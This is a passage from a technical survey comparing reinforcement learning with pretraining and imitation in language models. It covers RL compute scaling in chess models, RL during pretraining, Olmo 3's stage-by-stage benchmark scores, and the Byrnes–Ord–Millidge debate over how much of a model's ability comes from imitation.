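The team also worked out how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement training. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement achieves little on a weak model. As the budget grows, additional pretraining helps less and reinforcement should get a larger share. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement rose from 5% to 32%. When the team also used the fitted law to choose the model size, the best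 share rose from about 20% to 28% as the best size grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters.

This advice applies to pass@1. In the larger models, reinforcement hardly changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

### Moves that the model almost never considered

In chess, researchers can list every legal move in a position and calculate the probability the model gives each one. The team did this for a 50-million-parameter model before and during reinforcement training.

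On easy puzzles, reinforcement mostly raised the probability of a correct move that was already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. In one position, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a single wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement then made the right move the most likely. On other hard puzzles, reinforcement further raised the probability of a wrong move that had been the most likely from the start.

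Together, these changes help explain why pass@16 stays flat. Reinforcement training makes some correct moves likely enough to appear in 16 samples and makes others less likely, so the model solves different puzzles but about the same number in total.

The team also tested the idea behind Karan and Du's sampler, that reinforcement amounts to raising the original probabilities to a power. After 750 training steps, the best single power was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the probabilities before and after reinforcement. Reinforcement sharpened the model's choices on average, but by very different amounts in different positions.

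However, a move counts as nearly absent here if its probability is under 5%, and a move with a probability of 4% would turn up at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time. Some of these discoveries would therefore count as sharpening in a test with hundreds of samples. The models also learned to consider more and better first moves, but they still struggled with lines that required looking more than about five moves ahead.

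Shen and colleagues tested their law on written mathematics using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, taken between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Each checkpoint received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement training. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher scores after reinforcement training, and checkpoints with more pretraining also improved faster.

### Reinforcement in the middle of pretraining

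*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how much pretraining, if any, a model needs before reinforcement works in mathematics. The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they trained three copies on the same questions: one by reinforcement alone, one by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, and one by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement.

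On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, reinforcement training worked surprisingly early. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, roughly 800 million of them mathematics, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. From about 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement alone beat fine-tuning on written solutions and matched the combination of the two, even though it didn't use those solutions.

The early figure is the best of four runs. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved greatly and others did not improve at all, though they differed only in their random starting conditions. Rewards during training were almost the same in good and bad runs, so the failed models had apparently learned superficial patterns that earned rewards but did not help on new problems. Results became stable after 10 billion tokens.

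On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement alone added 5 to 10 points at every checkpoint but never caught up with fine-tuning. This fits the arithmetic results, since a small model rarely solves a competition problem by itself but can learn from a written solution even if it would never have found the method. With the same model and checkpoints, whether imitation or reinforcement worked better depended on the difficulty of the problems, so the contrast between GSM8K and MATH is a reason not to ask which is better in general.

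On GSM8K, the team also found that pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly when reinforcement followed fine-tuning (sharpening), while both rose when reinforcement started directly from the pretrained checkpoint (expansion). *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar contrast. When fine-tuning had taught separate skills, the reinforced model stayed ahead of the fine-tuned one even with hundreds of attempts, but the fine-tuned model caught up at 32 attempts if its training had already covered the combined task.

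From about 10 billion tokens on, all three methods reached similar pass@32 scores on GSM8K. Reinforcement added less after fine-tuning because fine-tuning had already made most of the gain that direct reinforcement made by itself, so the difference does not show that reinforcement discovers more when it comes first. Whether a study finds sharpening or expansion can therefore depend on which stage reached the solutions first. This matters for most published comparisons, because developers usually fine-tune a model before reinforcement.

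### From small models to large ones

GRPO works the same way at any model size, so the edge-of-competence condition should also hold for larger models, as long as developers measure difficulty by the model's own success rate. Counting operations would not work as a measure of difficulty for AIME problems, which are often hard because they require finding an idea.

Larger models also provide some direct evidence. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three problems after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. Yuan and colleagues' main result therefore seems to hold for ordinary mathematics and for models hundreds of times the size of those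 trained on arithmetic. But pretraining had exposed these larger models to an unknown amount of mathematics, so the study can't show where their ability to combine problems came from.

The numerical results are much less likely to carry over to large models. School problems made up 1% of a very small body of text. One thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text would be 14.8 billion tokens, more than the arithmetic model's entire training text. If the number of examples matters more than their share, a large model's pretraining text may contain enough examples of almost every basic skill for reinforcement to build on. No experiment here tested this, since all the arithmetic models had the same amount of pretraining.

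The same goes for the chess law. Shen and colleagues used it for total budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{21}$ calculations, while their method of counting gives about $3\times10^{24}$ for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining alone. They warn that the fitted numbers are not predictions for language models, because chess has a tiny vocabulary, exact checking and no need for general knowledge. Developers have given reinforcement a larger share of compute, in line with the law, but they may have done so simply because reinforcement was working and had taken little compute to expand.

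None of these studies reproduces the long reasoning of o1 or R1. The arithmetic models could write at most 1,024 tokens and the chess models 3,072, while R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 by the end of its training. Results from small models may therefore understate what reinforcement training can do for a large model that has enough tokens to correct itself.

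## OLMo 3: scores after each training stage of an open model

The small models in the previous section have fully known training data, but they are too small for long competition solutions. Large reasoning models can write such solutions, but their developers rarely publish the text they trained on. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), can write them too, and Ai2 has released its training text, code and checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The best version scores about 80% on AIME 2024. Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid, a March 2026 successor with a different architecture, matches Olmo 3 on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens, a gain in pretraining efficiency.

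### Data and compute

The table lists the training stages of Olmo 3 Think, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The GPU-hours are the number of Nvidia H100 chips multiplied by the time each stage took, so they include time lost to crashes and time spent on some testing.

| Stage | Data | GPU-hours (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, about three-quarters web pages | 980,000 |
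| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs that the team averaged | 37,000 |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents | 25,000 |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples, two passes | 37,000 for four trial runs |
| Preference tuning | up to 200,000 pairs of answers | at most 1,200 per run |
| Reinforcement (Olmo 3) | 105,000 prompts, 750 steps | 27,000 |
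| Longer reinforcement (Olmo 3.1) | the same prompts, up to step 2,300 | 113,000 more |

OLMo 3's reinforcement training took 140,000 GPU-hours in all, about 14% as many as its pretraining. For R1-Zero, the reinforcement training took 3.6% as many GPU-hours as training DeepSeek-V3. The 14% figure overstates how much computation OLMo 3's reinforcement training used relative to pretraining, because the chips that updated the model sat idle three-quarters of the time while the model generated its attempts.

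The team kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining and saved it for mid-training. Nearly a fifth of the mid-training text was synthetic mathematics, including 100 new variants of each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. Another 8% was chains of thought generated by other models. Long-context training then extended the model's context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

The reinforcement stage used a version of GRPO without the bias toward long wrong answers. Mathematics made up less than a third of the prompts. The rest covered programming, general chat and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. A language model graded the chat answers, so this stage was not purely RLVR.

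### The scores

Figures in brackets are gains over the row above, in percentage points.

| After | Test conditions | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 worked examples, 1,024 tokens | 26.7 | – | – | – |
| Mid-training | same | 46.9 (+20.2) | – | – | – |
| Long-context training | same | 42.9 (−4.0) | – | – | – |
| SFT | no examples, 32,768 tokens | 95.6 (not comparable) | 73.5 | 66.2 | 55.7 |
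| Preference tuning | same as SFT | 95.9 (+0.3) | 76.0 (+2.5) | 70.7 (+4.5) | 57.6 (+1.9) |
| Reinforcement | same as SFT | 96.1 (+0.2) | 76.8 (+0.8) | 72.5 (+1.8) | 58.1 (+0.5) |
| Longer reinforcement | same as SFT | 96.2 (+0.1) | 80.6 (+3.8) | 78.1 (+5.6) | 56.7 (−1.4) |

The MATH score rises by 52.7 points between long-context training and SFT, but the test conditions also changed. The base model was given four worked examples and limited to 1,024 tokens, while the fine-tuned model was given no examples and a limit 32 times as high. For comparison, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.7% under the first conditions, and its instruction-tuned version, which is not a reasoning model, scored 80.2% under the second. A large part of Olmo's rise may therefore come from ordinary training in answering questions and from the higher token limit.

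The mid-training gain is easier to interpret because the test stayed the same. Extra training alone doesn't explain it. The model averaged 27.5% on three mathematics tests after training on a 100-billion-token mixture without mathematics, code or chains of thought, compared with 57.3% after training on the final mixture. But some of the gain on MATH comes from practising for that test, since mid-training included 750,000 variants of its training problems.

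Most of the GPQA changes are too small to interpret. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their tests on the same models, GPQA scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for AIME 2024, where they averaged 32 attempts at each question. They also report two different GPQA scores for the final model, 56.7% and 57.5%.

AIME 2025 is a less clean test for OLMo 3 than for models released before the exam, because one of the web collections used in mid-training runs to June 2025, four months after the exam. The team removed passages that matched test questions from the mid-training text, but such filters miss paraphrases. Removing leaked questions lowered scores on MATH, while a complete leak of GSM8K had not helped the model, perhaps because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

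### Who wrote the reasoning examples

The model already scored 73.5% on AIME 2024 after SFT, compared with 80.6% at the end of training. As with s1 and LIMO, however, the SFT score includes the results of other companies' reinforcement training, because Olmo learned from the outputs of models that had gone through it. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote most of the mathematical and programming solutions, with up to 16 for a problem, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for chat, safety and several smaller categories. Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, says in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the recipe is distilled from leading open and closed models.

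The same problem affects the base model. Its mid-training text included solutions by QwQ, the Gemini solutions that the s1 team had collected, and reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a comparison at equal length, adding chains of thought and instruction examples to an earlier mixture raised the average mathematics score from 43.1% to 48.7%, before any SFT. So reasoning models contributed to Olmo's scores at the second stage, four stages before its own reinforcement training began.

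Preference tuning also relied on other models, though it is not imitation in the sense used here. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its standard loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the better answer, $y_r$ is the worse one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Qwen3-32B wrote the better answers and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote the worse ones.

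An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter version shows why the team added the preference-tuning stage. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 71.0% to 61.0%, while preference tuning on the same answers, paired with bad ones, raised it to 75.7%. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned almost all it could by imitation. That may be too general, since they tried only one teacher's answers and suspect that those were weaker than the ones the model had already copied. But the experiment shows that answers can be useful for preference tuning even when further SFT on them lowers the score.

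### Reinforcement straight from the base model

The team trained a separate set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement training directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, without SFT or preference tuning. They collected mathematics problems from four public sets, kept one from each group of similar questions, and removed those that matched test questions or the earlier training text. They also dropped problems the base model solved in all eight attempts, which left 13,300.

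Scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose steeply in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that, though the team plotted these results without listing the numbers. Pass@32 also rose, and the team concludes that reinforcement training pushed the model beyond its initial capabilities. By the usual definition, this is modest evidence that training expanded what the model can do, but 32 attempts are few. In tests by Yue and colleagues, some base models overtook their reinforced versions only after hundreds of attempts.

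To check for contamination, the team repeated the training with random rewards. Random rewards had earlier raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points on MATH-500, a test whose problems Qwen had partly memorised. They did not improve Olmo's score on any test, and some scores fell. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that they had removed the overlap between training and test data.

The check supports the narrower conclusion that the gains from correct rewards did not come from reinforcement training drawing out remembered answers or useful habits regardless of the reward. It can't establish that the training data are free of test problems. Random rewards had also done little for the older OLMo 2, and Spiesberger and colleagues later found reworded copies of many programming test problems in Olmo 3's training data.

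RL-Zero also differs from DeepSeek's R1-Zero in its base model. Olmo's had trained on about 8 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning, whereas DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add any to its own. The experiment therefore measures what reinforcement training adds to a base model already prepared for reasoning. That preparation seems to matter, because when the team applied the same method to an early base model with too little reasoning data, its answers did not get longer during training.

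### Why the gains are not shares of credit

If $s_k$ is the score after stage $k$, the gains in a table like this always add up to the total:

$$s_n-s_0=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(s_k-s_{k-1}).$$

The gains would add up to the total improvement whatever each stage contributed, so their sum doesn't show that they are shares of credit. Each gain measures what a stage added to a model that had been through all the earlier ones. To find out how much the final model's scores depend on a stage, we would need to leave that stage out and run the others. Six stages have 64 possible combinations, and the main table covers only the six produced by adding the stages in order.

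The team did test four combinations on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement where they used it.

| Training after the base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| SFT + preference tuning | 74.6 | 62.7 | 72.7 |
| SFT + reinforcement | 70.0 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| SFT + both | 73.2 | 64.2 | 74.1 |

On AIME 2025, reinforcement added 4.8 points directly after SFT but only 1.5 after preference tuning. Preference tuning and reinforcement together added 6.6 points, less than the 9.9-point sum of their separate gains. The two stages seem partly to correct the same failures, so whichever comes second looks less useful. In the Llama experiments, by contrast, mid-training and reinforcement had a positive interaction. Each row is a single run, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

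A late stage also has less room to improve the score. After SFT, the 32-billion-parameter model had only 4.4 points left to gain on MATH. After preference tuning, all the reinforcement together added 7.4 points on AIME 2025, removing a quarter of the remaining failures. Reinforcement had more room on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where it nearly doubled the score from 34.4% to 68.1%.

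The gain from reinforcement also depends on when developers stop training. Reinforcement had added 0.8 points on AIME 2024 after 750 steps and 4.6 points after 2,300. The team stopped there because it ran out of compute, though scores were still rising.

Long-context training lowered the model's MATH score by 4 points, but it was still necessary. Without it, the model would have been limited to 8,192 tokens at a time, but its attempts during reinforcement training averaged more than 10,000. The benefit appears in the rows for later stages.

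Olmo 3.1 Instruct is a sister model that answers without a separate chain of thought. The team fine-tuned the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint on examples without chains of thought, then applied preference tuning and reinforcement training.

| After | AIME 2024, Think | AIME 2024, Instruct | AIME 2025, Think | AIME 2025, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.5 | 12.7 | 66.2 | 8.2 |
| Preference tuning | 76.0 | 35.2 | 70.7 | 23.3 |
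| All reinforcement | 80.6 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 57.9 |

Reinforcement added 4.6 points to the reasoning model's score on AIME 2024 and 32.6 to the Instruct model's. Slightly different prompts and the Instruct model's limit of about 16,000 tokens per attempt, half the reasoning model's, are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The Instruct model had much more to gain. It had also learned from long solutions before the second round of fine-tuning taught it to answer briefly, so reinforcement may have partly restored an earlier ability.

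## How much a finished model owes to imitation: Byrnes, Ord and Millidge

Olmo 3's scores after each stage do not show how much of the finished model's ability comes from imitation. In July 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that nearly all of a finished model's ability comes from imitation, even though developers now use much of their training compute for reinforcement. In a well-known earlier version of this idea, Yann LeCun told a 2016 conference that learning by prediction was the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry on top, as Lambert recounts in his lecture on reasoning models.

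Byrnes accepts that reinforcement makes models far more useful, but he thinks imitation contributes much more, comparing reinforcement to an elephant and imitation to Mount Everest. He classifies a gain by its origin rather than by the training method, so if one company trains a model to copy the reasoning of another company's reinforced model, he counts the gain as reinforcement. By that rule, the gains from LIMO and the R1 distillations count as reinforcement, as do some of Olmo 3's mid-training gains.

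Byrnes bases part of his case on experiments by Yue and colleagues, Karan and Du, Gan and Isola, and Venhoff and colleagues, and he cites *ProRL* as evidence on the other side. He warns against relying heavily on any of these studies, because they used open models and older reinforcement methods. The rest of his case is based on how little information reinforcement conveys, how readable chains of thought still are, and how much companies pay for text to imitate.

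### Bits of selection

To put numbers on his claim, Byrnes counts how far each kind of training raises the probability that a model completes a task. Each doubling of the probability is one bit:

$$B=\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

In Byrnes's invented example, imitation brings a model's success rate on a task up to 0.1%, and reinforcement then raises it to 90%. That 900-fold increase is $\log_2 900$, or about 10 bits. Byrnes credits imitation with 322 bits, which implies a starting probability of $10^{-100}$. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have about that chance of writing one particular 20-token answer.

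The result depends almost entirely on this starting probability. The table keeps Byrnes's 0.1% and 90% and changes only the starting point.

| Starting point | Starting probability | Bits from imitation | Bits from reinforcement | Reinforcement's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, one particular 1,000-token solution | $10^{-5000}$ | 16,600 | 9.8 | 0.06% |
| Random tokens, one particular 20-token answer | $10^{-100}$ | 322 | 9.8 | 3% |
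| An older model that succeeds once in a million attempts | $10^{-6}$ | 10 | 9.8 | 50% |
| A random whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME | $10^{-3}$ | 0 | 9.8 | 100% |

Random parameters are a reasonable starting point for explaining a finished model's whole ability, and Byrnes's conclusion then follows almost automatically. For explaining why scores rose between 2023 and 2025, the natural starting point is an older model, and the split could be close to even. The last row shows a problem with the measure, because a program that guesses numbers gets the same credit as a base model that can read the problem and attempt a solution.

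Changes that count as the same number of bits can also differ greatly in value. Raising a probability from $10^{-100}$ to $10^{-90}$ counts as 33 bits, but nobody would notice the difference. Byrnes makes a similar point in reinforcement's favour when he says the step from 0.1% to 90% matters a great deal in practice.

One might object that reinforcement sometimes starts from a success rate far below 0.1%. In the earlier example of a problem with twenty steps, it raised the success rate from $10^{-20}$ to 36%, a gain of 65 bits. Byrnes replies that such problems need long answers, so a random model's chance of success is lower too. If each step takes 10 tokens, that chance is around $10^{-1000}$, and imitation still supplies about 3,250 bits. This reply works only if one accepts random tokens as the starting point.

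### A signal on every token or one per attempt

Byrnes takes his theoretical argument partly from Toby Ord, who had also estimated how o1's scores depended on reinforcement compute. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement training give a model for each token it processes.

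Pretraining gives the model the correct next token at every position. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and identifying one takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. Once the model accounts for how common each token is, the correct token supplies about 11 bits of new information. This falls to about 3 bits when the model can also use the preceding text, and Ord takes that figure as typical of most of pretraining.

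In reinforcement training on checkable problems, the only feedback is whether the whole attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit of information however long the attempt. Ord assumes attempts of at least 10,000 tokens for the first reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For agents working on tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, which gives about 3 million times less per token than pretraining.

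The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added that the verdict is often worth much less than one bit. Suppose the answer is a single token, which the model gets right with probability $p$. Imitation shows the model the right token, which conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits. Reinforcement reveals only whether the model's own guess was right, which conveys on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Success rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a right-or-wrong verdict |
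|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (a random token) | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A verdict gives a weak model almost no information, because failure was nearly certain anyway. In the last row, reinforcement appears to convey more than imitation because the two columns measure different things, as readers of Patel's post pointed out. The first measures how surprising one particular answer is, and the second is an average over success and failure. Anyone who sees the right answer also knows whether the guess was right, so a verdict can't convey more. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the right one conveys 1.49 bits on average and a verdict on the model's guess conveys 0.91.

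By a rough estimate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement training could convey at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or less than a megabyte. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens could convey about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. That is about 50 bits per GPU-hour for reinforcement training and 16 million for pretraining. Yet R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME 2024 from those attempts, so the amount of information a model receives poorly predicts how much its scores improve.

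Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. Developers can raise the limit for reinforcement training by giving partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. One of Byrnes's commenters suspects that companies already go further, by having people give a model hints until it solves a problem and then training it on the solution with the hints removed. Ord adds that some bits are more useful than others, because whether a model succeeded at a task nearly always matters to that task, while much of the information in internet text concerns things like the exact wording of a hasty comment.

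The low information rate also doesn't fully explain why scores rise so slowly with reinforcement compute. If reinforcement always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to convey the same information, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift sideways but keep the same slope. A reader made this objection to Ord, who agreed that the explanation didn't quite fit. Scores may rise slowly partly because attempts get longer during training. R1-Zero's attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps.

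Byrnes suggests that if reinforcement took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information and therefore, unless the learning rates were drastically different, about 0.01% of the change in the model's parameters. The step from information to parameter change is doubtful, because the number of bits does not determine the size of the change. The reinforcement gradient includes a term for every token of an attempt, scaled by the reward. A 10,000-token attempt therefore contributes 10,000 terms, although its reward carries only one bit. Many of these terms cancel over a long run, so the total change may still be small.

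### Millidge's reply

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had found arguments like Ord's convincing and was puzzled that reinforcement training worked so well. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes brings large gains in just ten steps. Two days after Byrnes's post, Millidge published an explanation, which Byrnes regards as compatible with his own view.

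Millidge answers that the two kinds of training supply information about different things. Each bit from pretraining helps the model predict a token, and most tokens in a document have little to do with whether the document is useful for solving a problem, whereas a bit from reinforcement training is about success at the task itself. Pretraining supplies far more information in total, but the part relevant to any one task can get lost among everything else the model is learning to predict.

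The gradient shows how reinforcement can ignore irrelevant tokens. Let $x$ be a choice of wording that has no effect on whether an attempt succeeds, and let $A$ be the attempt's advantage. Because the two are independent, the average push on that choice is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]=0.$$

If a model adding up the primes below 20 sometimes starts with "First" and sometimes with "The primes are", both openings appear in right and wrong answers alike, so reinforcement training's updates for and against each opening cancel on average. With only a few attempts, they cancel imperfectly and the signal is noisy. Counting 1 as a prime does affect whether the answer is right, so the updates against it accumulate. A model that imitates someone else's solution learns the opening as well as the mathematics.

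DeepSeek's Dev3 reached about the same AIME 2024 score as R1-Zero by imitating 800,000 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per example and one bit per token, those examples would have conveyed 800 million bits, about 150 times the most that R1-Zero's verdicts could have. Many of the examples taught other skills, but much of the information in the rest must have been wording and layout that didn't affect the score.

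Millidge compares reinforcement to a familiar effect in pretraining. When developers reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the loss drops suddenly because the model can make finer adjustments. That improvement is spread over a huge variety of prediction tasks, while reinforcement concentrates a similar gain in precision on the few tasks that earn rewards. Millidge thinks reinforcement moves the parameters only a short distance but in a very precise direction, which in a large model can change behaviour a great deal.

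This also explains why the base model has to be strong. A model cannot learn English from a few million bits, and early reinforcement systems that learned video games from nothing needed enormous amounts of practice. Millidge says mid-training raises the success rate enough for verdicts to be informative and reduces how much reinforcement has to change the model. The AI researcher Jason Wei similarly advises in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is useful until the model sometimes succeeds, and that the model should then learn from its own attempts because its strengths differ from those of people.

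Part of Millidge's evidence is weaker. He points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement, and concludes that the objective must make the difference. DeepSeekMath and Yuan and colleagues found such a gap, but it may come from reinforcement's penalty for wrong attempts, which this kind of fine-tuning leaves out. Samineni and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, argue that the usual formulation, in which the state is just the text so far, makes the problem so simple that it does not quite need reinforcement learning.

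### Small changes and large budgets

Several commenters objected that Byrnes's measures underweight what matters most. One wrote that a complete reinforcement algorithm fits in about 500 lines of Python, while pretraining fills a model with facts such as a particular bakery's best-known pastry. If reinforcement mainly changes a model's general methods of reasoning and its goals, a small amount of information could change nearly everything users care about. Byrnes broadly agreed but replied that pretraining also shapes goals. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has already learned something like goal-directed behaviour from human text.

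Another commenter asked why companies would use 20% or more of their training compute on reinforcement if it is so inefficient. Byrnes guesses the share is about 20% but allows that it could be over half. He answered that reinforcement makes the small change companies want, and that they can get the same change by imitation only if a stronger model already exists to copy. Others pointed to diminishing returns. If the part of the pretraining loss that training can still remove falls with compute as $C^{-0.05}$, ten times as much pretraining compute removes only 11% of it. Reinforcement can then be the better use of the next dollar even if imitation produced most of the ability so far.

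The same reasoning weakens Byrnes's argument from companies' spending on text for imitation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he writes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts and would be unlikely to do so if it didn't improve their best models. This shows that more such text is still worth buying, but not what share of the models' existing ability came from imitation. Large reinforcement budgets likewise don't show that reinforcement supplied most of that ability.

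The spending figures also combine imitation and reinforcement. Byrnes cites a claim that each company spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on "data", but that seems to include reinforcement environments, and he could not find a breakdown. Millidge had already described the same mixture in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Companies pay people with doctorates to write questions and worked answers, and pay for replicas of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for models to practise on. Some of the worked answers may mainly prepare a model for reinforcement, as mid-training does.

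Millidge mainly argued there that better data, more than better algorithms, drove recent progress. For example, Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the much weaker Llama 2 but was trained on far more text aimed at the skills that tests measure. He proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel has published a small version of that experiment. Judged by fairly easy tests, better public data made pretraining about 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs made it about 3.7 times more efficient. The models were very small, and careful text selection probably matters more for small models than for large ones. The results support Millidge's claim about pretraining, but the experiment included no reinforcement training, so it can't settle how much that training contributes to a reasoning model.

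### Readable chains of thought

Byrnes's other argument is that chains of thought are still mostly readable. Those of leading models contain some odd language, but they are much closer to ordinary prose than to strings of random tokens. A model that learns by imitating human text will write readable text. Reinforcement usually rewards only the final answer, so over a long enough run the reasoning should drift toward whatever works best, readable or not. Byrnes infers that reinforcement has not changed the models very much.

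But developers also work to keep the text readable, as DeepSeek did when it turned R1-Zero into R1. R1's readability comes partly from that effort, so it is weaker evidence about how far reinforcement would otherwise have changed the text. R1-Zero is the better test, and it partly supports Byrnes, because it reasoned in recognisable words even though it sometimes mixed languages.

Reinforcement training might also leave language readable because language is a good tool for reasoning. In an informal experiment, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement used a narrower range of tokens in its chains of thought than the ordinary instruction-tuned version, with about 0.7 bits less entropy per token. If reinforcement had strongly favoured packing more information into each token, the entropy should have risen. The experimenter considered this weak evidence because the experiment measured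 only how often each token appeared.

The most serious objection is that readable text can hide a large change in how the model computes. A chain of thought may leave out important steps, use familiar words in new senses, or fail to reflect what produced the answer. Mathematicians also use ordinary notation to write down ideas they first had in some other form. Byrnes replied that a model could learn some new ways of thinking while its text stayed readable, but could not be completely transformed without the text becoming hard to follow. He compared a teenager in a first number theory course with the same person years later as a research mathematician, whose notes the teenager could not follow. This is a reasonable limit on how much has changed, but it is a much weaker claim than saying reinforcement has had little influence.

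Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that chains of thought will probably stay readable for some time because models get most of their abilities from imitation. Either inference may be sound, but using both would be circular, because the conclusion of each is the premise of the other.

### Where the views predict different abilities

Byrnes predicts that models should do well in fields where people have written a lot, insofar as they depend on imitation, and wherever a program can check the result, insofar as they depend on reinforcement with automatic checks. The examples in this table are illustrative.

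| | A program can check results | Results are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of human text** | Software debugging, competition mathematics: both views predict strength | Literary criticism: strength if imitation is enough |
| **Little human text** | A newly invented game: strength if reinforcement is enough | Both views predict weakness |

Models do best in the top left, as Byrnes notes of debugging, where they can draw on human explanations and also run tests. AIME and the physics questions in GPQA belong there too. Both views predict success there, so the most impressive results are the least help in deciding between them.

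Ord and Millidge also predict that reinforcement training will improve models less broadly than pretraining did. With each new model from GPT-3 to GPT-4, users found abilities that the developers had not aimed for, because pretraining covered thousands of subjects at once. Ord expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on reinforcement, with large gains in the areas they train on and smaller ones elsewhere. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made another harder to learn. Millidge likewise expects sharp improvement on rewarded tasks and little change, or slight losses, on others. R1-Zero's MMLU score rose by less than 2 points, which fits this pattern, but it started at 87% and had little room to improve.

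The bottom-left cell of the table would be the most informative. Reinforcement can succeed there in principle, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go through self-play and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of both games in training runs of up to 72 hours. Byrnes says he has not seen reinforcement do anything similar for a language model in a field far from human thought. He mentions the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. Mathematicians could understand the disproof with concepts they already had, which is consistent with his view but is limited evidence, because a proof can be new and difficult without requiring new concepts.

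The experiments with invented string functions and systems of algebra come closer, since reinforcement helped models solve longer problems than they had practised. But the researchers supplied the rules, and the models already knew how to follow instructions and work through a problem in steps. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model could build a whole field of knowledge from checkable rewards without human text.
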